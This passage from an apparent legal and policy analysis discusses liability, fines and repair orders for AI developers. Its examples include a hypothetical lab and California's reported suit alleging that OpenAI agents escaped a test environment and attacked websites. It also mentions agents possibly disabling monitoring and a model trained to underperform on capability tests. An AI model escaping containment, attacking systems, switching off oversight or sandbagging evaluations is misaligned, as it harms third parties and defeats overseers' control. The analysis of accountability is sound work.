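Developers often pay outsiders to test their models or build the test environments, but a contract with an evaluator usually can't relieve the developer of its legal duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider to evaluate its model, and SB 53 requires the developer itself to follow its framework. Larch would still owe these duties whatever its contract with its evaluator said, though the contract may let it recover some of its losses if the evaluator was careless.

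Claims by victims are less straightforward. American courts don't usually hold a company liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but they make exceptions for some important duties. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a woman's brakes failed and she hit another car. She had paid a mechanic to overhaul the brakes three months earlier and had no reason to suspect he had done it badly. California's Supreme Court held her liable anyway, because the law required her to keep the brakes working and she could not pass that duty to the mechanic.

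A court might take the same view of a developer that hires a contractor to isolate a model with hacking skills. The danger is at least as serious, and a developer can check the contractor's work more easily than a motorist can inspect her brakes. But the motorist had broken a specific rule about brakes, whereas no statute yet specifies how to isolate a test environment. A developer could therefore argue that its only duty was to choose a competent contractor.

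The evaluator may owe a duty of its own, though courts disagree about how far this duty extends. In a case decided by the House of Lords in 1995, a surveyor had recommended permanent repairs to a damaged cargo ship, the *Nicholas H*, then let it sail with temporary ones after its owners objected. The ship sank within days. The Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed no duty to the cargo's owners, partly because shipowners were mainly responsible for the ship and because the organisation worked for the general safety of shipping. METR and other non-profit evaluators could make a similar argument.

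In a later case, courts disagreed about whether an inspector was liable. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved the quality system of a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a certification body has no general duty to make surprise visits or inspect the products, but must act if it has evidence that something is wrong. German courts rejected the claim of the patient whose case had led to this ruling, while French courts ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate other women.

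A duty to act on warning signs would suit AI evaluators. An evaluator with three weeks and limited access can't guarantee that a model is safe, and full liability might drive small organisations out of the work. But an evaluator that notices an internet connection in a supposedly isolated test environment should tell the developer at once and stop the test. Evaluators should also state what they could not examine, because executives may otherwise treat a narrow test as approval of the whole model.

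To avoid a repeat of Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, the contract between a developer and its evaluation partner should name who checks the isolation, who watches the test and who can stop it. If the contract omits these jobs, a regulator should hold the developer responsible for the gap, because the developer chose the partner, supplied the model and knew the most about what the model could do.

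Texas wants the court to bar OpenAI from releasing new models to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator finds them safe. The evaluator would have the power to stop a release, which Larch's reviewer lacked, and it would be much harder to argue that the evaluator owed a duty of care only to the company paying for the test. OpenAI would still have to follow its own framework, even for a model the evaluator had approved.

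## Setting the size of the fine

AI laws set maximum fines for developers but give little guidance on choosing an amount below the maximum. An authority that has proved its case against Larch must still decide how much larger the fine should be for a firm-wide failure than for one team's error. Criminal courts and financial regulators have methods for this, and an AI regulator could borrow from them.

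### The maximum fines

The EU has by far the highest ceiling. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so if Larch had a turnover of €20 billion, it could be fined up to €600 million. Article 101, as published by the European Commission, does not specify whether a parent company's revenue counts, which could greatly affect the maximum fine for a laboratory owned by a much larger company.

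American ceilings are much lower. Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million per violation. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue can face this penalty, so the maximum for one violation is always less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue. New York will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *§ 1427. Violations*, 2026). Illinois set the same two amounts in SB 315 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois can also penalise developers for failing to obtain the required independent audit (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

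Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that when the Illinois law was signed, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called it a beginning.

California is suing OpenAI under the older Unfair Competition Law. It is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK. That amount is far smaller than €600 million, but the total depends on how many violations the court finds.

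### What counts as one violation

SB 53 does not define a single violation. Suppose Larch's framework requires a reviewer's signature on every release, but the company leaves the reviewer's post empty for a year. It ships eight models without a signature, and these lead to 20 security incidents. The maximum penalty could be any of these:

| How the court counts | Violations | California, SB 53 | New York or Illinois | Unfair Competition Law, one defendant |
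|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broken process | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $2,500 |
| Each release | 8 | $8 million | $22 million | $20,000 |
| Each incident | 20 | $20 million | $58 million | $50,000 |
| Each day | 365 | $365 million | $1,093 million | $912,500 |

The New York and Illinois figures are based on the assumption that every violation after the first carries a fine of up to $3 million. A court might instead reserve the higher amount for a company that breaks the law again after an earlier penalty, which would lower the totals.

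The right way to count violations may depend on the duty. If Larch fails to report incidents, each missing report naturally counts as one violation. If it ignores its own framework, counting incidents is harder to justify, because the breach is releasing the model without sign-off, regardless of what somebody later did with it.

In California's case against OpenAI, the 80 incidents that the state alleges would produce $400,000 in penalties against the two named defendants. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as a violation would produce $3.5 million. The claim that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading could bring far larger penalties if the court counted a violation each time somebody saw one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for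 each of more than 240,000 violations.

Other safety laws specify in advance how to count a continuing violation. American aviation law counts each day, or each flight where applicable, as a separate violation, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code. Pipeline operators face fines of up to $200,000 a day, capped at $2 million for a related series of violations, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 60122. Civil penalties*. An operator fined the daily maximum reaches that cap after ten days.

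A limit of this kind protects a company from a ruinous fine for one repeated mistake. But it suits company-wide failures badly, because these often consist of many related violations with one cause, so the companies with the worst controls would benefit most. Counting each broken process as one violation has the same drawback. A developer whose whole review was a sham could have one violation, while a developer with a sound review and four unrelated slips would have four.

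Basing the fine on the number of releases seems best for most breaches of a framework. Each release gives managers a chance to notice that the review isn't working, and each one earns the company money. Basing it on the number of incidents would punish a developer for searching its records thoroughly. Developers might combine several small releases into a large one to reduce the fine, so the authority would still have to consider how dangerous each release was.

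### What it takes to deter a company

Economists have a simple formula for the size of a fine, which grew out of Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968):

Fine = harm ÷ probability of punishment

Suppose that skipping a safety test causes $10 million of harm and the authority catches one such failure in four. The fine should be $10 million ÷ 0.25 = $40 million. The company would then pay $10 million on average each time it skipped the test, so it would run any test that cost less than that. If the fine were only $10 million, the company would pay $2.5 million on average and would save money by skipping a test that cost $6 million.

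Compensation counts towards the total. If the company also had to pay its victims $10 million whenever the authority caught it, a fine of $30 million would be enough.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million looks weak by this measure. With the same one-in-four chance of punishment, the expected penalty is $250,000, which may be less than the cost of a serious laboratory study. Companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, so they won't necessarily skip every test that costs more than the expected penalty. But the penalty adds little to those worries unless a court counts many violations.

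The formula doesn't work when the harm is catastrophic. If Larch's model helped to cause $100 billion of damage, the formula would require a $400 billion fine, but Larch might be worth only $50 billion. Its shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a $400 billion fine would deter them no more than a $50 billion one. A company close to bankruptcy has even less to lose.

An authority can avoid this by fining the company for the risk before any harm occurs. If an unsafe release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $100 million, and the fine would be $400 million. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the fine would be $4 million. No one can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for a new model, so the authority could use the formula to justify almost any fine.

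The company's gain is often easier to estimate than the harm. If denying the reviewer any power to delay launches saved Larch $5 million per release, and the authority caught one release in four, a fine of $20 million would cancel the expected gain. The authority could estimate the saving from budgets and launch plans. Boeing's criminal penalty in 2021 matched its estimated saving on pilot training, which would have cancelled the expected gain only if Boeing had been certain to get caught. Boeing also paid much more in compensation.

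However, the amount a company gains from a violation is a poor measure of the danger it creates. Larch's reviewer could have found the swapped files by opening one of them, so the company saved almost nothing by withholding access. A fine based on that saving would be far too small for releasing a model that can help someone grow a pathogen.

The formula also leaves out culpability. If both versions of Larch caused the same harm and were equally likely to get caught, they would pay the same fine. An authority that wants to punish a firm-wide failure more heavily also needs a way to measure culpability.

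### The American points system

American federal judges use a points system, set out in chapter 8 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), to work out fines for companies convicted of federal crimes. The fine calculation excludes environmental offences. Judges must consult the guidelines but don't have to follow them. The guidelines would not govern a civil penalty under SB 53 or a fine under the AI Act, but they are a useful model because they turn a judgement about the company into a number.

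The judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of an amount from a table, the company's gain from the offence, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. If the company was merely careless, a large loss does not raise the base fine.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raises the amounts in the table for inflation, effective 1 November 2026. In the new table, a base fine of $100 million corresponds to offence level 36, the third-highest level. For an offence committed before that date, judges still use the older table, where the same amount corresponds to level 37.

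Every company then starts with a culpability score of 5. The judge adds up to 5 points if senior people took part in the offence, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it, or if managers throughout the company tolerated it. The number of points added depends on how many people the company employs. The judge adds more points for a recent record of similar misconduct, a breach of a court order or obstruction of the investigation.

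The judge subtracts 3 points if the company had an effective compliance programme when the offence happened. The judge subtracts another 5 if the company reported the offence promptly, before disclosure or an official investigation was imminent, and then cooperated fully and accepted responsibility. This second reduction is 2 points if the company only cooperated and accepted responsibility, and 1 point if it only accepted responsibility.

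The final score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier. With a base fine of $100 million, these are some possible results:

| Company | Score | Range of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Contained error, effective programme, self-reporting | 5 − 3 − 5 = −3 | $5–20 million |
| Contained error, no effective programme, self-reporting | 5 − 5 = 0 | $5–20 million |
| Contained error, no effective programme, cooperation only | 5 − 2 = 3 | $60–120 million |
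| Contained error, no credit | 5 | $100–200 million |
| Pervasive tolerance in a company of 5,000 or more, self-reporting | 5 + 5 − 5 = 5 | $100–200 million |
| Pervasive tolerance in a company of 5,000 or more, no credit | 5 + 5 = 10 | $200–400 million |

The lowest fine in the last row is ten times the highest fine in the first. English judges make a similarly large distinction in safety cases.

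Self-reporting accounts for most of the reduction in fines at the lower end. A company with a contained error can reach the lowest range without an effective programme if it discovers the offence and reports it in time. The judge can still consider a score below zero when choosing a figure within the range, so a company with a good programme might pay nearer $5 million than $20 million. But the programme may help most by allowing the company to find the offence before anybody else does.

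Whether managers tolerated an offence affects the fine much more than whether that tolerance was confined to one division or spread throughout the company. In an example from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, managers tolerate an offence throughout a 200-person unit of a 1,000-person company, which adds 3 points. Tolerance throughout the company would have added 4. On a base fine of $100 million, the extra point would raise the range of fines from $160–320 million to $180–360 million.

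This is sensible for a case like the second Larch. Its head of product received a written concern about the score and released the model without checking. If the release were a crime, a judge could find him wilfully ignorant of it, and his seniority would count heavily against the company even if the other divisions were sound.

The number of employees is a less suitable measure for AI. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reasons that misconduct by managers is a greater breach of trust in a larger organisation, and that widespread tolerance of misconduct there creates a greater risk of other crimes. A developer with 190 employees would get at most 2 extra points for its managers' involvement, however powerful its models. An AI regulator could replace headcount with the capability of the models the company handles.

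Very few companies earn the credits. Judges applied the fine calculation to 36 organisations in the 2025 fiscal year, and only one had an effective programme and none had reported itself, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*. Companies that report their own offences often avoid prosecution and so never appear in these figures, which means the figures don't necessarily show that credit doesn't work.

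### How British and EU regulators weigh a breach

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators that fined TSB, sets fines in five steps. It first takes away any profit the firm made directly from the breach. It then rates the seriousness of the breach from 1 to 5 and usually multiplies the revenue from the relevant part of the business by the corresponding percentage (0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%). The revenue normally covers the whole period of the breach, so a longer failure leads to a larger fine.

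Serious or systemic weaknesses in a firm's procedures, management systems or internal controls point towards level 4 or 5, even if they affect only part of the business. A breach points towards the lower levels if it shows no sign of a widespread problem, or if the firm committed it by accident or through negligence.

If Larch had earned £400 million from the model during the breach, level 2 would give £20 million and level 5 would give £80 million. The regulator would then adjust the figure for factors such as the company's record, cooperation and repairs. It could raise a fine that was too small to deter, and would take off up to 30% for an early settlement.

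Revenue is a poor starting point for a fine over a model that never reached customers, such as the one OpenAI mainly blames for the Hugging Face attack, because 20% of the model's revenue would be zero. The British regulator can use a different measure when revenue does not reflect the harm or potential harm, and an AI regulator would need the same freedom. It might start from the cost of developing the model.

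Article 101 of the AI Act gives the European Commission fewer factors to consider. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, keep the fine proportionate and appropriate, and take account of commitments the company made to it during an investigation or in a code of practice. Unlike Article 99, which covers fines for other companies such as makers of high-risk AI systems, Article 101 doesn't list cooperation, self-reporting, previous breaches or the quality of the company's controls.

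The Commission could still consider these when it assesses the gravity of the breach or what fine is proportionate. A useless review that covered every release is graver than one missed signature. But a company deciding whether to report a failure can't calculate what it would gain by reporting, whereas the American points system would let it make a rough estimate. The Commission could fix this by publishing its method for setting fines before it imposes the first one.

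It should also explain what credit it will give for signing the Code of Practice. The European Commission's text refers to commitments a provider has *made*, which could be read as rewarding companies just for signing. It would make more sense to reward companies for keeping their commitments and to treat a broken commitment as evidence that the company knew what it should have done.

A company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, but the court can increase it as well as reduce or cancel it.

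### Why give credit at all

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), by Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, explains why it can backfire to deny a company credit for good controls that failed. When a company monitors its staff, it discourages misconduct, but it also produces evidence that an authority can use against it. If the company must pay the full penalty for everything it finds, it may prefer not to monitor them.

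Suppose ten of Larch's releases break the law each year, the authority discovers two, and the fine for each is $5 million. Larch pays $10 million a year. An internal audit would make staff more careful and reduce the number of illegal releases to six. But it would also document five of the six, and the authority would obtain the documents. Larch would then pay $25 million a year, plus the cost of the audit, even though the audit had made its releases safer.

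If the fine fell to $1 million for each breach that Larch found and reported, Larch would pay $5 million, and the audit would be worthwhile if it cost less than the $5 million saved. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour a high standard penalty with a reduction for companies that monitor, report and cooperate. The standard penalty has to stay high because a company gains little from a discount on a small fine. Any discount under SB 53 would be small because the law caps the fine at $1 million.

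The deterrence formula helps to set the size of the reduction. In the earlier example, a company that stayed silent had a one-in-four chance of paying $40 million, so silence cost it $10 million on average. A company that reports itself is certain to pay, so reporting is cheaper only if the fine is below $10 million. The reduction therefore has to be more than 75%, and a discount of 20% or 30% would not be nearly enough.

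The most serious objection is that companies will buy the appearance of compliance. Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that there was little evidence that internal compliance structures reduced misconduct, and that many were largely window dressing. A company knows much more about its programme than a judge does. Written policies also cost less than a reviewer who can stop a launch, so a rational company will choose the policies if both earn the same 3 points.

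This is a good reason to make credit hard to earn. The authority should ask the Justice Department's questions about whether a programme has enough power and works in practice, but it should also ask for examples. A developer could cite a release that its reviewer delayed, or a dangerous result that staff found and acted on before launch. The two mix-ups that the first Larch's reviewer caught would qualify.

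Under the American guidelines, a company normally gets no credit for its programme if a senior manager took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. The company can recover the credit only if the person running the programme reports directly to the board, the programme found the offence before outsiders did or were likely to, the company reported it promptly, and nobody responsible for running the programme was involved. These conditions are a useful safeguard because they depend on what the programme achieved and would be difficult to satisfy with paperwork.

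A regulator should also avoid rewarding the same controls twice. If it has chosen a low level of culpability because Larch's review was generally sound, it has already given Larch credit for that review. Any further reduction in the fine should depend on something else, such as reporting the failure quickly.

### Credit for repairs

A company should also get credit for repairing its safety review, but less than for reporting promptly. A company that has fixed its review is less likely to release another dangerous model, so it needs less deterrence. But if a company could cancel its fine by repairing its controls after an incident, other developers would have little reason to pay for good controls beforehand.

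A developer that replaces a faulty test the week it discovers the fault should therefore get more credit than one that waits for a subpoena. Credit should also depend on evidence that the fix works. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI said in October that it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, notified affected organisations and published its findings. The stronger safeguards would justify a substantial reduction in the fine only if someone outside the company had tested them, preferably with agents that were trying to get round them. The notifications and published findings are easy to verify but don't make the next test any safer.

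Authorities must also be careful about deducting a company's spending on repairs from its fine. Larch should have paid for a working review in the first place, so deducting the full cost would leave it no worse off than a competitor that had paid on time. Under the American guidelines, judges subtract money spent on remedying the harm from the company's gain, then add what remains of the gain to the fine. The spending does not cancel the fine itself.

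### Several authorities and one failure

More than one authority may want to punish the same failure. City & State PA (2026) reports that the coalition of states seeking information about the Hugging Face attack wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. California has already sued, and the European Commission is also making inquiries.

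A developer can face several lawsuits without being punished twice for the same conduct. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged effects on children and other users when California filed its case. Those lawsuits concern different conduct and different victims. Even in cases about the same attack, one authority might punish a misleading statement and another the failure to report the attack.

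American law offers limited protection against repeated fines for the same conduct. The constitutional ban on double jeopardy mainly covers criminal punishment, so it usually doesn't prevent several civil penalties, as the Supreme Court explained in *Hudson v. United States* (1997). It also doesn't stop a state and the federal government from each prosecuting the same conduct, which the court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019).

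New state laws may increase the overlap. According to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, Illinois will treat a developer as complying with its law if the developer meets designated federal requirements, should Congress or a federal agency create any. But a developer that fails to meet those requirements will also violate Illinois law. Developers therefore won't have to follow two sets of standards, but they could still be penalised twice for the same failure.

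EU law gives more protection within the EU against being punished twice for the same conduct. In *bpost* (2022), a Belgian postal company had faced fines from both a postal regulator and a competition authority. The Court of Justice allowed two sets of proceedings over the same facts if the laws served different purposes, clear rules made the duplication predictable, and the authorities coordinated. The combined penalties also had to match the seriousness of the offences. An AI developer could rely on these limits if the Commission and a national data protection authority both fined it over the same incident. A fine in California would not prevent the Commission from imposing its own.

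The deterrence formula shows why authorities should coordinate their fines. If the correct total is $40 million and five authorities each impose that amount, the company pays $200 million and might respond by abandoning useful tests or reporting nothing to anyone. Having several authorities also makes punishment more likely, so each could impose a smaller fine than it would alone.

For now, though, the American AI laws are more likely to punish too little than too much. If California, New York and Illinois each fined a developer for a first violation, the fines would total at most $3 million. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes that in about every hour and twenty minutes. Excessive punishment is mainly a risk under the EU's much higher ceiling and under older laws that let a court count hundreds of thousands of violations.

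Under the guidelines, American judges may set a lower fine within the range because of a punitive sanction from another authority, but not because of payments that only compensate victims. An AI regulator could adopt this rule. If California had already fined Larch for the unsigned releases, New York could deduct the part that punished the same conduct and still impose its own penalty for a report that Larch never sent to New York. For this to work, each authority would have to publish how much of its fine was for each breach.

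## Orders that make the developer repair its safety review

After paying a fine, Larch could launch its next model under the same rules. Its reviewer would still see only a summary of the test results and be unable to stop a launch. A large enough fine might persuade the directors to change this, but they would choose the repair themselves, and nobody outside the company would know whether it worked. An authority that wants a particular defect repaired has to order the repair and then check it.

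### From promises to withdrawal

These are the main orders, starting with the mildest:

| Order | Who can impose it | What triggers it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments | European Commission, or an attorney general by agreement | The company offers to change something | The terms of the agreement |
| Corrective measures under Article 93 | European Commission | A breach of the documentation duties, or an evaluation that finds a serious systemic risk | Article 93 sets no end date |
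| Interim measures | European Commission | Urgent danger and an apparent breach | The rules set no time limit |
| Injunction | A court, often at an attorney general's request | An unlawful practice that may continue | A date in the order, or a later court decision |
| Independent monitor | A court, or prosecutors as part of a settlement | Doubt that the company will reform unsupervised | A fixed term, often two or three years |
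| Limit on growth or releases | The Federal Reserve, for banks; for AI, probably a court or the Commission | A failure of governance across the company | Proof that the company has made the repairs |
| Withdrawal from the market | European Commission or a court | A danger that milder orders can't contain | Permission to return, if it ever comes |

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can begin with a "structured dialogue". If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. This is quick and uses the provider's knowledge of its own systems, but a provider will tend to offer whatever burdens it least. If the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case under its Implementing Regulation.

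OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California shows how little a negotiated commitment may cover. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions to ensure that the company would prioritise safety, but these were mainly about who oversees it. They left decisions about isolating test environments to the company.

Under its power to request corrective measures, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the representatives that foreign providers must appoint in the EU. Oddly, it cannot do the same for Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. For those risks, it can request "mitigation measures" only after it has evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern. If Larch's useless review had so far approved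 only harmless models, the Commission might be unable to order a repair this way. A provider that ignores a valid request risks a fine.

The Commission can use interim measures to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. Suppose Larch plans to launch on Friday and its documents show that nobody has tested the model for biological misuse. An interim order could stop the launch while the Commission investigates, but it would not repair the review. The AI Act doesn't mention interim measures, so a provider might argue that the Commission had no authority to create them in an implementing regulation.

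In California, a court can order whatever is necessary to prevent an unfair business practice. Anyone who intentionally violates such an injunction faces a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A violation that lasted a year would therefore cost at most about $2.2 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. But a court can also hold a company in contempt.

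Courts can enforce an injunction only if it is specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order that Larch must "test its models safely" could fail for the same reason, while an order to give a named reviewer the raw results at least ten days before each launch would be much harder to challenge.

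Withdrawing a dangerous model does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. It also leaves in place the review that approved the model, so the authority should order the developer to repair that review as well. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after the FTC alleged that its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement also required safeguards for any later use.

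### What California wants from OpenAI

California is asking the court for an injunction and an order to end the alleged public nuisance. It also seeks civil penalties, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Mint, the injunction would be an order to stop violating the law and ensure that OpenAI tests and develops its models safely. To avoid the problem in *LabMD*, the state will have to turn that request into specific instructions.

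Some of California's allegations against OpenAI suggest what such orders might require. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to put in place the continuous monitoring that its own *Preparedness Framework* called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. The court could order OpenAI to run that monitoring during every test in which agents use tools. It could also require an outsider to check that the agents can't switch it off.

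The demand that OpenAI give up profits may achieve less. The attack happened during an internal test, which earned no revenue directly, so the state would have to show how much OpenAI gained by testing with weak safeguards.

According to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, OpenAI announced a voluntary pause in training its most capable models on 25 September 2026, and the pause ended on 1 October. Six days might be enough to fix a faulty network setting. But OpenAI decided for itself when the problem was solved, whereas under an injunction it would have to convince a judge.

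A separate lawsuit by a group of nonprofits goes much further, asking a court to block OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Anthropic and others from developing more advanced AI at all, according to Mint. Such an order would stop careful and careless developers alike and give none of them a reason to repair their safety reviews.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

The best-known order tying a company's growth to the repair of its controls is the one the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banking groups, imposed on the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank's employees had opened millions of accounts that customers never authorised. On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. Banking Dive puts the limit at $1.95 trillion in assets. It was the first such cap the Federal Reserve had imposed, according to Schroeder (2026), in *La Fed met fin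 à la mesure d'exécution imposée à Wells Fargo*.

The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explains that the bank had pursued growth without managing all its main risks. It also lacked effective risk management across the firm, so news of serious problems did not reach the board properly. The cap therefore limited growth, which managers had put ahead of the controls. Customers could still deposit money and take out loans. Every director had to sign the order, and the bank agreed to replace four of them, although the order did not require the replacements, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

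Wells Fargo had 60 days to submit plans for better board oversight and risk management, according to JD Supra. An independent reviewer approved by the Federal Reserve would then check the improvements by 30 September 2018. The bank told investors that the cap would stay until the reviews satisfied the Federal Reserve, and that another review would later test whether the improvements worked and lasted.

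The bank might therefore have hoped to escape the cap within a year, but doing so took more than seven. The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* lifted the cap on 30 May 2025 and left the other requirements in force. By then the regulator had reviewed the outside assessments and completed its own (Federal Reserve (2025)). It ended the whole action in March 2026, after the bank showed that its improved risk programme was effective (Federal Reserve (2026)).

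The asset cap probably hurt Wells Fargo more than any fine. By one measure, it cost the bank about $39 billion in profits (ThinkAdvisor, 2025), about 23 times the $1.7 billion penalty that an American consumer regulator imposed in 2022. InsuranceNewsNet's *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* quotes an estimate that the bank's shares fell 10% to 15% relative to other banks' as soon as the Federal Reserve announced the action.

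Critics disagree about whether the cap was too easy or too hard to escape. Senator Warren's office (2024) objected to lifting it based on an analysis that the bank had paid for. It also listed problems that emerged while the cap was in force, including wrongful foreclosures and vehicle repossessions. Karen Petrou, a consultant on bank regulation, argued in American Banker's *Wells shed its asset cap — but it isn’t clear why* that seven years of limbo suggested a failure of supervision, and that regulators keep orders in place too long because they fear blame if a bank misbehaves after its release.

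Warren's objection is weaker than it sounds, because the Federal Reserve had to approve the reviewer and also made its own assessment. Petrou's is harder to answer, because although the order set deadlines for the bank's plans and first review, a bank that missed the target could remain capped indefinitely. No one can tell how much of the repair was due to the cap, since the bank was also paying fines and changing its senior managers. The case shows that a regulator can keep up pressure until a company finishes its repairs, but not that the pressure speeds them up.

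### A release limit for Larch

An equivalent order for the second Larch might look like this:

- Larch may keep selling its current models and may release urgent security fixes.
- It may not release a more capable model, or let employees use one outside testing, until the named controls work.
- The named controls are the reviewer's access to the raw results, her power to stop a launch, and a check by a second person on every test result.
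- An outside reviewer, whom the authority chooses and Larch pays for, tests the controls and reports to both.
- The authority must decide within 30 days of the report. The limit expires after a year unless the authority publishes its reasons for renewing it.
- The outside reviewer returns a year after the limit ends to see whether the controls still work.

The outside reviewer could slip swapped files into 59 practice submissions. If Larch's staff caught all 59, the reviewer could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of such faults. The outside reviewer should also try other faults, such as a test run on the wrong model, and check what happens when Larch's own reviewer delays a real launch.

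The hardest part is defining "more capable". The Federal Reserve could use total assets, which appear in a bank's accounts, but no single number measures a model's abilities. An authority could limit the computing power that Larch uses to train a model, but better training methods might still produce a more dangerous one. The authority could cap test scores instead, though Larch might then train a model to do badly on those tests. Limiting both would be harder to evade.

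A limit on releases would also miss failures like the one at OpenAI, where the model mainly responsible was for internal use only. In such cases, the order should limit the dangerous activity itself. For example, it could bar OpenAI from running more hacking tests with reduced safeguards until outside experts had tried and failed to break out of the test environment.

### What changes a company's behaviour

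The broadest review of the evidence, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), combined 80 results from 58 studies of how laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these affected corporate offending. Each alone had limited effect, while combinations significantly reduced offending. This supports using a fine and a repair order together. But the combinations varied, so the review can't show which parts mattered, and many of the studies could not rule out other explanations for a change in behaviour.

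*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) gives firmer, experimental evidence about inspections. Injuries at California workplaces that inspectors had picked at random fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces they did not visit. Inspectors could order repairs as well as impose penalties, so the result is consistent with repair orders working when someone checks that they are carried out.

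Publicity can affect other companies too. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson found that one press release naming an American workplace with serious safety violations improved compliance among nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. Frontier developers already attract constant news coverage, so another announcement might affect them less.

There is much less evidence about monitors. In 2009 the U.S. Government Accountability Office reported that the Justice Department had no way to measure whether its settlements with companies, many of which required monitors, were effective. The law professor Veronica Root Martinez argued in *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023) that the public seldom learns whether a monitorship succeeded. Courts have sometimes helped keep the results secret, as in 2017, when an appeals court reversed an order to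 publish a monitor's report on the bank HSBC. The authority has good reasons to keep parts of a report on an AI developer secret, such as a description of how to escape its test environment, but it could still publish which controls had passed.

An experiment with pollution auditors gives an authority good reason to choose Larch's outside reviewer itself. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) moved a random selection of factories to a system that assigned each one an auditor, paid the auditor from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The new system changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show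 which mattered most.

None of these studies concerned AI, where flaws in safety controls may be harder to see than a missing guardrail on a machine. A developer's controls may look fine until they fail on a new model, so an authority should expect to repeat its checks.

### Matching the order to the failure

| What failed at Larch | Suitable order | Evidence that the repair worked |
|---|---|---|
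| Team error: the reviewer was ill, and one model shipped without her signature | Retrain the evaluation team and install a lock that blocks unsigned releases | The lock stops a practice release |
| Design defect: the reviewer saw only a summary and could not stop a launch | Redesign the review, with raw results and the power to delay | Staff catch planted faults, and a delay holds |
| Failure of operation: the rules were sound, but a third of releases went out unsigned | Appoint a monitor and send the authority a record of every release, waiver and override | Several releases in a row follow the rules |

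The wrong order can waste the company's time or make matters worse. Retraining the evaluator in the second case would leave the bad review in place, and rewriting the rules in the third would not help because staff would ignore the new ones too.

A monitor is also expensive, and would be excessive for one missed signature. A more severe order is reasonable when a company has already broken an agreement to reform, as prosecutors concluded Boeing had. A release limit best suits cases where the defect could let a very dangerous model through before the company finishes the repair, or where managers have shown they will delay the repair as long as they can keep launching models.

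### Expertise and rivals

A judge probably can't design a test environment that will hold hundreds of AI agents, and an order that names today's best test may be out of date within a year. Regulators have similar difficulties, and the AI Office is short of staff. But the Federal Reserve made Wells Fargo write its own plans, and then decided whether they were good enough. An AI authority could do the same and make the approved plan part of the order. This would leave the technical choices to the developer while giving a court something specific to enforce.

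The authority would still need people who could recognise a bad plan. The Commission can hire independent experts from a standing list, or appoint members of its scientific panel without a selection procedure. Providers can object to an expert who lacks independence, and the experts must keep what they learn secret. But these arrangements are for evaluating models. Someone who can break a monitoring system may know little about judging whether a reviewer dares to use her power, so the authority would also want people with experience of auditing companies.

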